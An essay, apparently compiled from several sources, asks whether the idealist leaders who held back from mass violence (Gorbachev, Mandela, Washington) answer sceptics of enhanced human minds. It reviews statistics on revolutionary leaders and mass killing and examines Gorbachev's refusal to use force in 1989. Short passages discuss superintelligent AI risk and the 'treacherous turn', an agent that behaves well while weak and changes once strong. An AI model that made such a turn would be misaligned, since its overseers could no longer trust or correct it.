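# Idealist leaders with great power who refrained from mass violence

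## What are these leaders meant to be counterexamples to?

Some political leaders have wanted to remake their societies and commanded forces able to kill on a vast scale, but did not use mass violence to do it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, kept Soviet troops in their barracks while communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. Nelson Mandela was imprisoned for twenty-seven years by South Africa's white minority government, became president in 1994, and took no revenge on the people who had run that government. George Washington gave up command of his army and later, in 1797, the presidency.

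These leaders' records bear on a dispute about whether to trust enhanced minds. An enhanced mind is a human mind, or one copied from a human brain, whose intelligence someone has raised well beyond the present human range. Nobody has made one yet, but some researchers hope to do so, by genetic or other means, and to give the resulting people the hardest problems to solve. Supporters tend to trust such minds because they would start out human and well-meaning. Sceptics respond with a list of well-meaning humans who were responsible for mass killings. Gorbachev, Mandela and Washington are offered in reply to that list. How well they answer the sceptics depends on exactly what the sceptics are claiming.

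### The argument from murderous idealists

An idealist leader is one who sincerely wants to remake society for the good of others, as far as words and conduct show. The sceptics' argument runs:

1. Sincere idealists with unchecked state power have repeatedly killed on a vast scale.
2. Enhanced humans might come to hold comparable power, or greater.
3. So a human origin and good intentions do not make a mind safe.

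Robespierre, who led the Terror during the French Revolution, is usually the first example given for step 1. City Journal's *Why Robespierre Chose Terror*, an opinion essay, presents him as a man who killed thousands of innocents in the belief that reason and morality were on his side, and groups Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot with him. Hitler fits the definition above badly, unless "others" means only Germans. The perpetrators sometimes talked this way themselves. *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016), a statistical study of which leaders start such killings, quotes Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy in Cambodia, who told an interviewer years later that theirs had been "a clean regime" and that enemy spies had wrecked it from the start.

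The scale is also fairly clear. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay, counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. *Utopian Ideologies as Motives for Genocide*, an encyclopedia article, argues that the twentieth century was so much worse than the nineteenth because mass movements took up old utopian visions and seized power.

An Econlib blog post (2012) denies that the killers were really idealists. It argues that the Leninist starts from atrocities that excite him and then looks for a moral argument that permits them. Its evidence is Raskolnikov, the student in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* who commits murder to act on a theory. He spends far more time on whether bloodshed could be justified than on whether his policies would work or whether gentler ones exist. A character in a novel is thin evidence about real Bolsheviks,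 but the test is a good one because historians can ask of any leader whether he or she looked for a less bloody way.

Another doubt is whether ideology caused the killing. In roughly 40 percent of episodes of mass violence, according to van der Maat in *Genocidal Consolidation*, governments killed people in areas they already held securely, as in Rwanda and Cambodia. Scholars had attributed such killing to the leaders' ideology because it did not deprive guerrillas of support. Van der Maat attributes it to rivalry within the ruling elite. Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, likewise treats mass killing as a strategy that a small group of leaders adopts to reach its main goals and counter threats to its power. This doesn't show that the leaders were insincere, since someone can believe in a revolution and also murder rivals to keep leading it. But it suggests that part of the danger comes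 from the leaders' situation rather than their ideals, and enhanced people would also have rivals.

The essay on fanaticism also narrows step 1 by identifying three traits of dangerous ideologies: complete certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Many people want a better world but have none of these traits. If the traits cause the harm, step 1 applies only to the idealists who have them, and it matters a good deal whether anyone can recognise those idealists in advance.

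tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 1* supports step 2, even though it argues at length for human intelligence amplification (HIA). It grants that if only a few people can use a technology, a morally deviant minority might capture it, or those with access might start to deviate. The proposed remedy is to give it to nearly everyone, so that the majority grows stronger along with the deviants. An essay from the University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes the point in step 3, that humans are "far from reliably human-friendly". The essay is about machines, but its concern that new intelligence would amplify the dark sides of human nature applies to enhanced people with little adjustment.

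### The claim on the other side

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the book's online supplement, proposes enhancing human intelligence as one way to avoid this. They think AI alignment, the problem of giving a powerful artificial mind goals that are good for people, is too hard for today's researchers. But they think people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch their own rationalisations and know when their ideas will work.

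Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that augmented humans would pose no major "human alignment" problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. There would still be the ordinary problem of getting people to work together under the right incentives, which matters more when the group's task is to create superintelligence. They expect this problem to be tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They add that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab and that preventing one would not necessarily be easy, but they think it is more feasible than controlling an artificial mind that nobody understands.

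This claim is more cautious than "good people can be trusted with anything", and Robespierre does not refute it, because revolutionary Paris was not a well-designed institution. The claim also assumes only modest enhancement. Those people would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger, so it gives little reassurance about anyone who did. History casts the most doubt on the word "visibly", since Robespierre's admirers called him the Incorruptible. If visible altruism before gaining power is a poor guide to conduct afterwards, good conduct would depend almost entirely on the institution.

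Other writers disagree over what power does to a person. *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?*, a forum post, interprets the saying that power corrupts as a claim about "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for when an agent behaves well while weak and changes once it is strong. The post accepts that most people might turn, but holds that some would not. On that view, the difficulty is finding a method to select those people.

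*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay from 2026, is more optimistic. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, means roughly what a person would want if they were wiser, knew every relevant fact and no longer had to defend their power. The essay argues that much of a dictator's cruelty comes from having to defend his power, since he must buy off cronies and crush rivals whether or not he enjoys it. Without that need, most of the cruelty should disappear. The essay makes an exception for fanatics, but guesses that the worst kind of fanaticism is incompatible with holding power. That guess is hard to reconcile with Stalin, Mao and Hitler, whose regimes are among the main examples in the essay on fanaticism. One commenter objects that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that security would only give them more room to do it.

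### Three ways to read "idealists kill"

Step 1 is the historical claim that idealists have killed repeatedly. People who use the argument usually mean something more general, which has at least three versions.

The boldest version of the claim is that all idealists with the means to kill will do so. A single counterexample refutes it. Almost nobody would defend this version when pressed, and Kim remarks in passing that most leaders do not choose mass killing.

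A more careful sceptic says that idealists are more likely than other leaders to commit mass violence. One restrained idealist doesn't refute this claim, just as one healthy ninety-year-old smoker doesn't refute the link between tobacco and cancer. Settling the question requires comparing rates of mass violence across many leaders of both kinds.

The remaining version is that idealists kill when nothing stops them. One case can refute this too, but only if nothing stopped the leader. A president who wanted a massacre but was blocked by parliament or the generals fits the claim. Something always precedes a decision not to kill, so if any such thing counts as having "stopped" the leader, no case could ever refute the claim. It is testable only if "stops" refers to external obstacles, such as a hostile army or an empty treasury, and not to anything in the leader's own mind, such as conscience.

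Even a counterexample that meets that standard would not refute step 3, which requires only that some sincere idealists with power have killed, and some have. Good cases can show that a mind of human origin is capable of holding great power safely, and perhaps why. For anyone who hopes to choose people for enhancement, knowing why is more useful than knowing only that it is possible.

### What a case has to pass

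The political scientist Scott Straus identified a similar problem in genocide studies. In *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), he argued that the field had no strong theory of why mass violence occurred in some places but not in others where it was equally likely. He called for the study of negative cases, where there was a real risk of mass violence but it did not occur. In a 2016 interview with the Fletcher Forum, he said that theories built only by comparing genocides would predict far more of them than have occurred.

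However, a leader who avoided mass violence is a counterexample only if such violence was a real possibility. Restraint means not ordering mass violence despite having both a motive for it and forces likely to obey. This gives four tests.

- Idealism: the leader sincerely wanted to remake society for the good of others. What he wrote before he had power, and what he gave up for the cause, count for more than speeches in office.
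- Means: the leader had forces that could kill on a large scale and probably would have. Kim, drawing on Straus, lists what this takes: coordinating the perpetrators, finding and reaching the victims, and keeping up the violence across time and territory. Obedience is the part that outsiders misjudge. Kim cites Serbia in 2000, Ukraine in 2004, and Egypt and Tunisia in 2011 as places where disobedience on the inside undercut the government's power to repress.
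- Motive: killing offered the leader something he wanted, such as saving the programme, the party or his own position.
- Violence declined: the leader knew that force was an option and turned it down. It is best if somebody close to him was urging it.

An invented case shows why means and motive belong on the list. A retired schoolteacher is elected president of an island of 30,000 people and sincerely wants to abolish poverty there. The island has eleven policemen and no army. Her government kills nobody, but we learn nothing about her character from this, because she could not have killed thousands even if she had wanted to. If she instead had a loyal army, but nine in ten people supported her programme and the rest complained but paid their taxes, we would still learn nothing from the absence of killing, because she would have nothing to gain by it. We would learn about her character only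 if a crowd were about to bring down the programme and a general offered to clear the streets by force.

Even then, her refusal would not be remarkable. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) looked at "maximalist" uprisings, which aim to remove a government or break away from it, and found that mass killings occurred in just under half of them. Many of the governments in the remaining cases surely had no idealist leader.

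The fourth test also depends on how many deaths count as mass killing. Kim uses the term for large-scale, sustained and intentional violence by agents of the state that kills many civilians. Perkoski and Chenoweth set the threshold at 1,000 civilian deaths, whereas Valentino sets it at 50,000 within five years. A leader whose soldiers kill two hundred demonstrators falls below both thresholds and can be classed as restrained under either. An account of any case should therefore include smaller killings, because they show that the forces would obey and raise the question of why the leader stopped there.

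### Four candidate explanations

When a case does pass, something still has to explain it.

The institutional explanation is that courts, parliaments, parties, armies or laws could have stopped or punished the leader. In *From Repression to Genocide*, Gates and Aydin (2008) report from their earlier work that limits on executive power are particularly effective against mass killing, while mass political participation alone makes a government more likely to target its own civilians. The circumstantial explanation is that the leader would have lost more money, allies or support by killing than he gained. The risks Kim lists are moral outrage, sanctions, mutiny, revenge and a ruined economy. A leader with pluralist values believes that several groups and several values have legitimate claims, and that none may simply override the rest. Straus told the Fletcher Forum that some leaders really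 do see their nation as plural and value it for that. Humility would mean that the leader doubted his judgement or importance enough to accept correction and eventually leave.

All four explanations are consistent with a leader avoiding mass violence, but they can be distinguished when one factor changes and the others stay the same. If institutions restrained the leader, there should be evidence of orders that were blocked or never given for fear of a court, and his conduct should worsen once the check is gone. If circumstances restrained him, he should spare people where killing would have serious consequences for him and kill where it would have few, and minutes of meetings should show frequent discussion of loans and allies. A pluralist should hold back even where force carries little risk, protect groups he dislikes as well, and have expressed pluralist views before they were useful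 to him.

Humility is the hardest of the four to isolate because it often occurs in the same person as pluralism. But a humble leader may defer to a party that orders a massacre, and a convinced pluralist may refuse to leave office because he thinks only he can protect every group. Evidence of humility would be a leader reversing a policy because a critic was right, or leaving office when he could have stayed. Memoirs are of limited use, since leaders are unlikely to admit that they spared a crowd because loans were due. Records made at the time are better, especially those of aides who wanted the leader to shoot.

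## How often do revolutionary idealists in power start mass killings?

Kim used a list of revolutionary leaders to compare how often different kinds of leader began a genocide or politicide in 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. This is the closest available evidence, because nobody has a list of idealist leaders. The 85 revolutionary leaders in the comparison held power for a total of 839 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). They began genocides or politicides several times as often as other leaders did, but at least four in five of them never began one in that period.

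### Definitions behind the count

Colgan (2012), in *Measuring Revolution*, introduced the list of revolutionary leaders. To be on it, a leader must have taken power irregularly, through armed force or mass demonstrations, which may be peaceful. The new government must also have made dramatic changes in at least three of these seven areas:

- the selection and power of the national executive
- property ownership
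- relations between state and religion
- the official political ideology
- the country's official name and symbols
- the legal standing of ethnic groups and of the sexes
- the presence of a ruling revolutionary council or committee

Only the senior leaders of the revolution itself qualify, so Lenin and Stalin count but Khrushchev, who fought in the Red Army as a young man, does not.

Kim's data on killings come from an updated version of a list that Harff published in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) as part of a US government project on early warning. Harff defines genocide as a sustained policy by a ruling elite or its agents that is intended to destroy an ethnic, religious or other communal group, in whole or in part. In a politicide, they choose their victims mainly for political opposition. Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths, so the roughly 900 Baha'is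 who died under Khomeini in Iran count as victims of genocide because the policy was sustained and aimed at the group. Harff leaves out brief massacres, such as the one in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in 1982. Kim counts each episode once, in the year it began, and drops the years in which it continued.

Harff also recorded whether each ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology, a belief system whose overriding purpose justifies "efforts to restrict, persecute, or eliminate certain categories of people". The category includes strict Marxist-Leninist states such as North Korea and East Germany, states such as Saudi Arabia that impose Islamic law and leave no room for other religions, and rigidly anticommunist military governments. It also includes regimes built on ethnic superiority, such as apartheid South Africa, and strictly secular nationalist ones, such as Turkey and Egypt.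 It excludes communist Poland because Harff exempts socialist governments that tolerated some independent organisations or a good deal of private business. By this standard, 51 percent of Kim's revolutionary leaders held an exclusionary ideology.

### The raw rates

| Type of leader | Share of country-years | Killings begun | Killings per 100 country-years | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
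| Revolutionary | 13% | 17 | about 2 | 18% |
| Other irregular, such as coup leaders | 17% | 8 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Regular | 70% | 16 | 0.3 | 3% |

In the text, Kim attributes 18 of the 41 killings to revolutionary leaders and gives this as 41 percent, but 18 of 41 is 44 percent. The correct number is almost certainly 17, which does come to 41 percent and appears in both Kim's appendix and one of the notes.

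The ten-year figures assume that the risk is the same every year. If a revolutionary leader has a 2 percent chance of starting a mass killing in any one year, the chance of getting through ten years without starting one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, so the chance of starting at least one is about 18 percent.

Counting leaders rather than years gives a similar answer. There were 17 killings among 85 leaders, so at most 20 percent of the leaders began one. Mao probably began two, since Harff lists separate Chinese episodes starting in 1959 and 1966, which would lower the maximum to 19 percent. The two methods agree because these leaders averaged just under ten years each in the sample. Colgan found that revolutionary leaders tend to stay in office longer than others, so the difference in killings between the two groups is larger per leader than per year.

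### Allowing for war, poverty and upheaval

Revolutionary governments are often poor, unstable or at war, and any of these might lead to killings no matter who was in charge. Kim therefore fitted a logit model, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event:

Pr(killing begins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βR + γX))

Here R is 1 under a revolutionary leader and 0 otherwise. X stands for everything else in the model, including civil and interstate war in the previous year, income per head, the degree of democracy, recent changes of regime, ethnic diversity, the end of the Cold War and the time since the country's last mass killing. The odds ratio, e^β, is how many times as high the odds of a new mass killing are under a revolutionary leader when everything else is equal. A separate term marks leaders who took power irregularly without a revolution, so the comparison is with leaders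 who took office by regular means.

Kim's estimate of β is 1.45, an odds ratio of about 4.3. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.8 to 10. The interval is wide because there were only 41 killings, and missing data on other variables reduced these to 32. The predicted yearly risk is 1.3 percent under revolutionary leaders and 0.3 percent under other leaders, or about 12 and 3 percent over ten years. This difference is almost as large as the effect of an ongoing civil war, which raises the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.7 percent. Irregular leaders who were not revolutionaries did not have a significantly higher risk than regular leaders.

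The result does not depend much on the choice of control variables. Kim ran the model with all 2,048 possible combinations of eleven controls, and β was always statistically significant and between 1.1 and 2.3. Imputing the missing data lowers β to 1.22, an odds ratio of 3.4. The result also holds after controlling for executive constraints. But all these models use essentially the same few dozen mass killings, so they don't test whether the pattern would hold in another period or with another list.

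That second doubt is serious. *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (Wayman and Tago, 2009) showed that predictions of mass political killing can change significantly depending on which of two major datasets a researcher uses. One covers genocide and politicide, as Kim's does, and the other covers "democide", a broader category of killing by governments. Later work has turned to other questions. *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?* (Hong and Kim, 2019), for example, examined threats from abroad rather than revolutions. Kim's result still needs an independent test, preferably with the broader data.

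### The role of exclusionary ideology

When Kim split the revolutionary leaders by ideology, only those with exclusionary ideologies had a significantly higher risk of starting mass killings than regular leaders, with an odds ratio of about 7.5. The odds ratio for the other revolutionary leaders was about 1.8, which was not significant. The difference between the two revolutionary groups was significant (p = 0.026).

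Kim's results suggest that the desire to transform a society is much less dangerous than a doctrine about which people have no place in it. Straus's comparison of African states, discussed later, points the same way. But the lack of a statistically significant effect for revolutionary leaders without an exclusionary ideology doesn't show that there is no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 5, so Kim's data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk than regular leaders to a much higher one.

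Kim also expected leaders of violent revolutions to be more dangerous than leaders of peaceful ones. The estimated odds ratio is higher for leaders of violent revolutions (about 5.7) than for leaders of peaceful ones (about 2.5), but the difference is not statistically significant.

Even an exclusionary ideology is a poor predictor of whether a particular leader will start mass killings. About 43 of the 85 revolutionary leaders had one. Even if those 43 began all seventeen killings, 60 percent of them began none. East Germany, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt are all on Harff's list of exclusionary regimes, but none is on the 2003 list of genocides and politicides.

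Harff's own test gave a weaker result than Kim's. It compared 35 civil wars and regime collapses that led to genocide or politicide with 91 that did not. An exclusionary ideology multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide by about 2.6, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance. In a country with none of the model's other risk factors, that would raise the probability from about 3 percent to 7 percent.

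The coding may also be circular, because anyone who judges a regime's ideology today usually knows whether it went on to kill. Harff worked from standard political handbooks, and an independent team repeated the coding, which guards against one person's idiosyncrasies. But the second team presumably also knew the outcome of well-known cases such as the Khmer Rouge.

### When the killings begin

Under revolutionary leaders, the risk of a new mass killing rises again after the first decade, which suggests that the chaos of revolution is not the only cause. Kim divided these leaders' time in power into five-year periods and compared each with non-revolutionary years. The odds of a new mass killing were about four times as high in the first five years, with no clear increase in years six to ten. They were about eight times as high in years eleven to fifteen and six times as high in years sixteen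 to twenty. The estimate for the next five years is higher still, but very uncertain.

Kim's appendix, which divides the time into three-year periods, shows that no mass killing began in years four to nine. Nine of the seventeen began between the tenth and twentieth years.

Kim suggests that some revolutionaries become disappointed with the society they have made and try to restart the revolution. The examples are Stalin's collectivisation of farming in the 1930s and Mao's Cultural Revolution in the 1960s. The elite rivalry that van der Maat emphasises could explain the Cultural Revolution equally well, since Mao used the campaign against senior colleagues. Kim's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they make it unlikely that the turmoil of the revolution alone explains the mass killings. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, similarly attribute some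 international effects of revolutions to the event itself and others to the new leader's time in government.

The ten-year figures therefore simplify the risk by treating it as constant from year to year. Eight years without mass killing under a revolutionary are also less reassuring than they seem, because the second dangerous period is still to come.

### Not starting a mass killing is weaker than refraining

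At least 68 of the 85 leaders began no genocide or politicide in the sample, but this does not show that all 68 exercised restraint.

Many of the revolutionary leaders who did not start mass killings may have had little motive to. Only a quarter of the revolutionary country-years were years of "state failure" (civil war, violent regime change or genocide). All seventeen killings began in such years, partly because the definition includes genocide, at a rate of about 8 per 100. For a leader under real pressure, that rate is a better benchmark than 2 per 100. A revolutionary leader who faced five years of state failure in a row would have about a one in three chance of starting a mass killing.

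About 40 percent of revolutionary leaders lost power within five years, well before the second period of high risk, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had still been in power in year twelve.

Harff's data also start in 1955, partly because reliable data from before then were scarce. They therefore omit all of Stalin's killings, since he died in 1953, and the Chinese communists' campaigns against landlords in the early 1950s. Kim's main analysis covers only the beginnings of killings, so a leader who continued one begun by a predecessor adds nothing to the count. Kim's appendix counts every year in which a killing was under way, which was 11 percent of country-years under revolutionary leaders and about 3 percent under everyone else.

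The largest omission is probably famine. For China under Mao, the 2003 list includes an episode with about 65,000 victims in 1959 and another with between 400,000 and 850,000 during the Cultural Revolution, but not the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions of people died. This is consistent with Harff's definition, which requires an intention to destroy a group, because Mao's aim was to industrialise the country quickly. Deaths from forced labour can be excluded for the same reason. But the Great Leap is close to the central example of what sincere visionaries can do with unchecked power, so a count that omits it understates the danger.

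Smaller or briefer violence can also be left out of the count. The 2003 list has no entry for Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe's soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland in the 1980s. A leader could fill prisons and torture opponents for years without appearing on the list.

### How well "revolutionary" stands in for "idealist"

Colgan classifies leaders by what they did, not by why they did it. A colonel who seizes power, abolishes elections, renames the country and rules through a revolutionary council has made changes in three of the seven areas. He counts as a revolutionary leader even if he only wanted power for himself. Including such leaders makes the 85 a poor sample of idealists, though it is hard to say whether it raises or lowers the rate of killing.

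Idealism is also only part of Kim's explanation for why revolutionaries kill more. They also tolerate risk, have used violence successfully before, and often come out of years of armed struggle with a disciplined and loyal organisation. Kim acknowledges that the data cannot show how much each factor contributes. Coup leaders also gambled on seizing power illegally, yet their risk of starting mass killings was not significantly higher than that of regular leaders. This is weak evidence that a willingness to gamble is not enough to explain the revolutionaries' higher risk. But coup leaders usually lack both a programme for transforming society and a battle-hardened movement, so it remains unclear which of the two makes revolutionaries more dangerous. This matters for enhanced minds because a person chosen for enhancement might share the revolutionaries' ideals but would probably not have an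 armed movement behind them.

Some of the leaders who refrained from mass killing are also more interesting because they had an obedient party and army, and so clearly had the means to kill.

Finally, the list leaves out idealists who came to power by ordinary means. Gorbachev's party colleagues chose him as leader, and Mandela became president after an election. Neither took power irregularly, so neither is a revolutionary leader under Colgan's rules, however much their countries changed under them.

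## Why did Gorbachev refuse force in Eastern Europe while people were killed in the Soviet republics?

In 1989 communist rule collapsed in six countries allied to the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev sent no troops to save it. In the years around then, Soviet forces killed civilians in Kazakhstan, Georgia, Azerbaijan, Lithuania and Latvia, all then Soviet republics. Gorbachev signed the decree behind one of these operations, the one in Baku in January 1990. Anyone who explains his restraint abroad by his character also has to account for those deaths.

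### The army he could have used

The Soviet Union kept about 380,000 soldiers in East Germany alone, and earlier leaders had used troops in Eastern Europe three times. In June 1953 Soviet tanks put down a workers' rising in East Germany. In November 1956 they crushed a revolution in Hungary, and roughly 2,500 Hungarians died. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and several allies occupied Czechoslovakia to end the Prague Spring, a programme of liberal reform that the country's own communist leaders had begun. Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, claimed afterwards that the Soviet Union had a right to intervene in any allied state where communist rule was in danger. Western commentators called this the Brezhnev Doctrine.

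In *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, the historian Mark Kramer argues that the army could still have enforced the doctrine in the late 1980s if the leadership had been willing to shed blood. He thinks any of the three hardliners who nearly beat Gorbachev to the top post in 1985 would have ordered it to do so. Nobody can verify this, but it is hard to see what would have stopped them.

Gorbachev was also an idealist in the sense used here. Svetlana Savranskaya's *The Logic of 1989* reports that he had long hoped to lead the socialist countries by purifying socialism, as he explained to Fidel Castro in 1988. His advisers had similar hopes. Georgy Shakhnazarov, who advised him on Eastern Europe, recalled at a 1998 conference (transcribed in the National Security Archive's *Dialogue*) that he and the other reformers inside the party apparatus were "true socialists and communists" who believed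 in a just and prosperous society and could also see the system's defects.

Gorbachev also had reasons to use force. The allied states were the Soviet Union's military buffer against the West, and losing them damaged his standing at home and raised doubts about whether the Soviet Union itself could survive.

### When he gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine

In the mid-1990s Gorbachev claimed he had told the East European leaders in 1985 that Soviet troops would never again rescue them. The transcripts of the meeting he had in mind became public in 2010, and according to Kramer they contradict his claim. Five days before he became general secretary, Gorbachev had called on party officials to show "constant readiness to defend socialist gains", which everyone present would have recognised as the language of the Brezhnev Doctrine. In 1986 he told the Polish party congress that socialist gains were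 irreversible, and he defended the martial law that Poland's government had used in 1981 against Solidarity, the independent trade union. In April 1987, when somebody in Bratislava asked him about the 1968 invasion, he first dodged the question and then said, "We came to the right conclusions then."

Savranskaya dates the change much earlier, to Gorbachev's first months in office, relying partly on his aides' memories. Kramer replies that two of the aides who support Gorbachev's story, Anatoly Chernyaev and Vadim Medvedev, did not start advising him until 1986 and so could not have known what he told the allies in 1985. Savranskaya also points to Gorbachev's anger in June 1985 over a *Pravda* article that many East Europeans took as a return to the old doctrine. He later removed the official who wrote it.

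Her best evidence comes from a Politburo meeting on 3 July 1986, where Gorbachev told the party's top leaders that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia "will not work". Kramer cites notes from the same meeting to show that Gorbachev had no intention of letting the bloc go. Both can be right, because Gorbachev could have concluded that military force no longer worked while assuming that he would never have to choose between using it and letting communist rule end. He had not yet faced that choice, and his public statements suggest that he had not thought it through.

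This suggests that restrained leaders are hard to identify in advance. In his 1985 speeches, Gorbachev came across as a dynamic party man who promised to defend socialist gains.

The policy changed in 1988. Gorbachev had by then promoted enough supporters to act without much fear of removal, and a new arms treaty had improved relations with the United States. He was also under economic pressure. In March he told the Politburo that they had to look after their own people first in trade with the allies. Foreign assistance was costing 41 billion roubles a year, and his prime minister reported that the world price of oil, the Soviet Union's main export, had fallen by more than two thirds. At a party conference in June he condemned imposing a social system on another country by any means, "let alone military".

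In December he announced to the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,300 tanks from Eastern Europe within two years, without asking NATO for anything in return. American intelligence analysts later estimated that this would remove half the Soviet tanks in the region. Some Politburo members warned that the allies would stop expecting Soviet help. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, resigned days before the speech and later called the one-sided cuts a betrayal. The cuts still left a very large army in place, but Gorbachev was now giving up military strength to back his promises instead of only making speeches.

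### The Khrushchev Dilemma and the decision of early 1989

In October 1988 Shakhnazarov warned Gorbachev and the Politburo that a crisis might hit the whole socialist world at once. He wrote that the symptoms were alike in every country because they all came from the economic and political model copied from the Soviet Union. He wanted Moscow to rule out military force in any future crisis. But he expected that a crisis in an allied state would oblige the Soviet Union to rescue it, with heavy material, political and even human losses. The way to avoid this was for the allies to reform first, but several of their leaders refused.

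Kramer calls the trap the "Khrushchev Dilemma", after Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who had to respond to the Hungarian revolution. Suppose a violent anti-Soviet revolt had broken out in Poland. Gorbachev might have been ruined whether he invaded or not. If he had done nothing, his opponents in the party would have accused him of recklessness and betrayal and tried to remove him. If he had invaded, he would have wrecked his reforms at home and his new relations with the West. His own policies also made a revolt more likely, because they were steadily reducing the fear of Soviet tanks that had done much to keep East Europeans off the streets since 1956.

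Gorbachev pressed the allied governments to reform, which could lower the risk of a revolt. He also tried to make it safer not to intervene if one occurred. On 24 January 1989 his adviser Vadim Zagladin sent him a memorandum calling for a review of every Soviet promise of military help to other states, including unpublished understandings from the Cold War. Zagladin feared that in "extreme circumstances" these promises might force the country into actions that would undo everything its new foreign policy had achieved. Gorbachev agreed at once, and within three days Zagladin was asking the ministries to start work.

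Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, defence minister Dmitry Yazov and Vladimir Kamentsev, who ran foreign economic relations, reported back on 25 March. In ten pages of legal argument, they wrote that the Warsaw Treaty, on which the alliance rested, and the separate treaties with each ally required Soviet help only against an attack from outside, not against internal unrest. The treaties with East Germany and Czechoslovakia did mention the defence of socialist gains, and the three men admitted that Westerners understood this to cover uprisings. Soviet leaders had understood it the same way until then, but the three now argued that the wording was too general to oblige anyone to send troops.

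They advised against rewriting the treaties because this would alarm the allied governments and might speed up the bloc's break-up. They also rejected Zagladin's suggestion of telling the Americans in confidence, arguing that the Americans would tell their own allies and the news would leak.

Gorbachev then persuaded the Politburo and the Defence Council, which oversaw the armed forces, to agree in advance that Soviet troops would not intervene even if communist governments fell. Only the members of these two bodies had the power to remove him. Once they had agreed, they shared responsibility for the policy and could hardly use it as grounds to oust him. Kramer quotes the advisory papers at length but no record of the Politburo's debate, so it is unclear how explicitly the members discussed losing the whole bloc.

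If Kramer is right, Gorbachev prepared for restraint months before the crowds appeared by reaching an agreement that made it less dangerous for him to refuse force. Such an agreement is something between a personal decision and an institution, and undoing it would have taken deliberate effort.

The Politburo kept the decision not to use force secret, even from the allied governments, for fear of demoralising them. In February, party experts had advised Moscow to stay somewhat vague about what it would do, so that opponents of socialism would not be tempted to test the limits. Savranskaya thinks the vagueness did help to keep the changes peaceful, because protesters who remembered 1956 and 1968 still feared Soviet tanks for some months and moved carefully.

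### What he turned down in 1989

Poland was the first serious test of the policy. Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest in the June elections, and by August it was about to lead a government. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, asked the allies to act together to stop it. The Soviet Politburo rejected the idea and sent him a protest. When the leader of the Polish communists threatened to block the new government to get more ministries, Gorbachev spent forty minutes on the telephone persuading him to give way.

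In East Germany, the danger came mainly from the government's own forces. Its leader, Erich Honecker, and his security minister hoped until the last moment that Gorbachev would approve a full-scale crackdown. Soviet officials told them through every channel that Moscow wanted change without repression, and the Soviet garrison received orders to stay in its barracks. Kramer thinks this made a massacre impractical, because the East German government could not carry out violence on that scale against strong Soviet objections. Local decisions also mattered, above all in Leipzig on 9 October.

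The case would be stronger if Gorbachev had overruled someone close to him who urged him to use force. Shevardnadze later wrote that he and Gorbachev came under pressure that autumn to repeat the interventions of 1953, 1956 and 1968. But Savranskaya found no evidence that anyone in the Soviet leadership proposed this, even in the memoirs of hardliners who came to detest Gorbachev. The pressure seems to have consisted of warnings about the consequences of losing Eastern Europe. The clearest calls for force therefore came from foreign allies. By then Gorbachev had replaced many of the colleagues who might have joined them.

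He could also see that force still worked. On 3 and 4 June the Chinese army ended weeks of protest around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing more than a thousand people by Kramer's estimate. Gorbachev had visited the city less than three weeks earlier. His aides told Kramer years later that the news left him shocked and nearly speechless, and one of them, Alexander Yakovlev, said they both realised at once that they had to avoid such methods. These accounts come from friends, and Gorbachev was more cautious in public. When the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov began to denounce the massacre in the Soviet parliament, Gorbachev switched off his microphone. Some weeks later he told the same parliament that he deplored what had happened and believed in solving such problems by dialogue. He evidently disliked the killing but also wanted to stay on good terms with the Chinese leaders who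 had ordered it.

### Four readings of the refusal

Nearly everyone agrees that Gorbachev chose not to use force. They disagree about why, and some doubt that he deserves much credit.

Savranskaya cites Gorbachev's personal aversion to bloodshed, noticed by many who knew him, as one of the influences on his policy. Records made at the time give this some support. In March 1989 he told the Soviet ambassadors in Eastern Europe that "we reject force in everything", and in May he told the Politburo that using it was out of the question, especially against the Soviet Union's own people. But neither statement proves a moral motive, since a leader who thought force useless would say much the same. He also justified the invasion of Czechoslovakia as late as 1987. If he had always found such violence intolerable, he either hid it or made an exception for violence his own party had committed before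 he came to power.

Savranskaya emphasises calculation. She argues that force would have been senseless, ineffective and probably political suicide. In February 1989, experts at a Moscow research institute similarly concluded that intervention would end Gorbachev's *perestroika* reforms and destroy the world's trust in him without preventing the collapse of the East European system. Kramer disagrees with the last point and thinks Gorbachev could certainly have kept orthodox communists in power.

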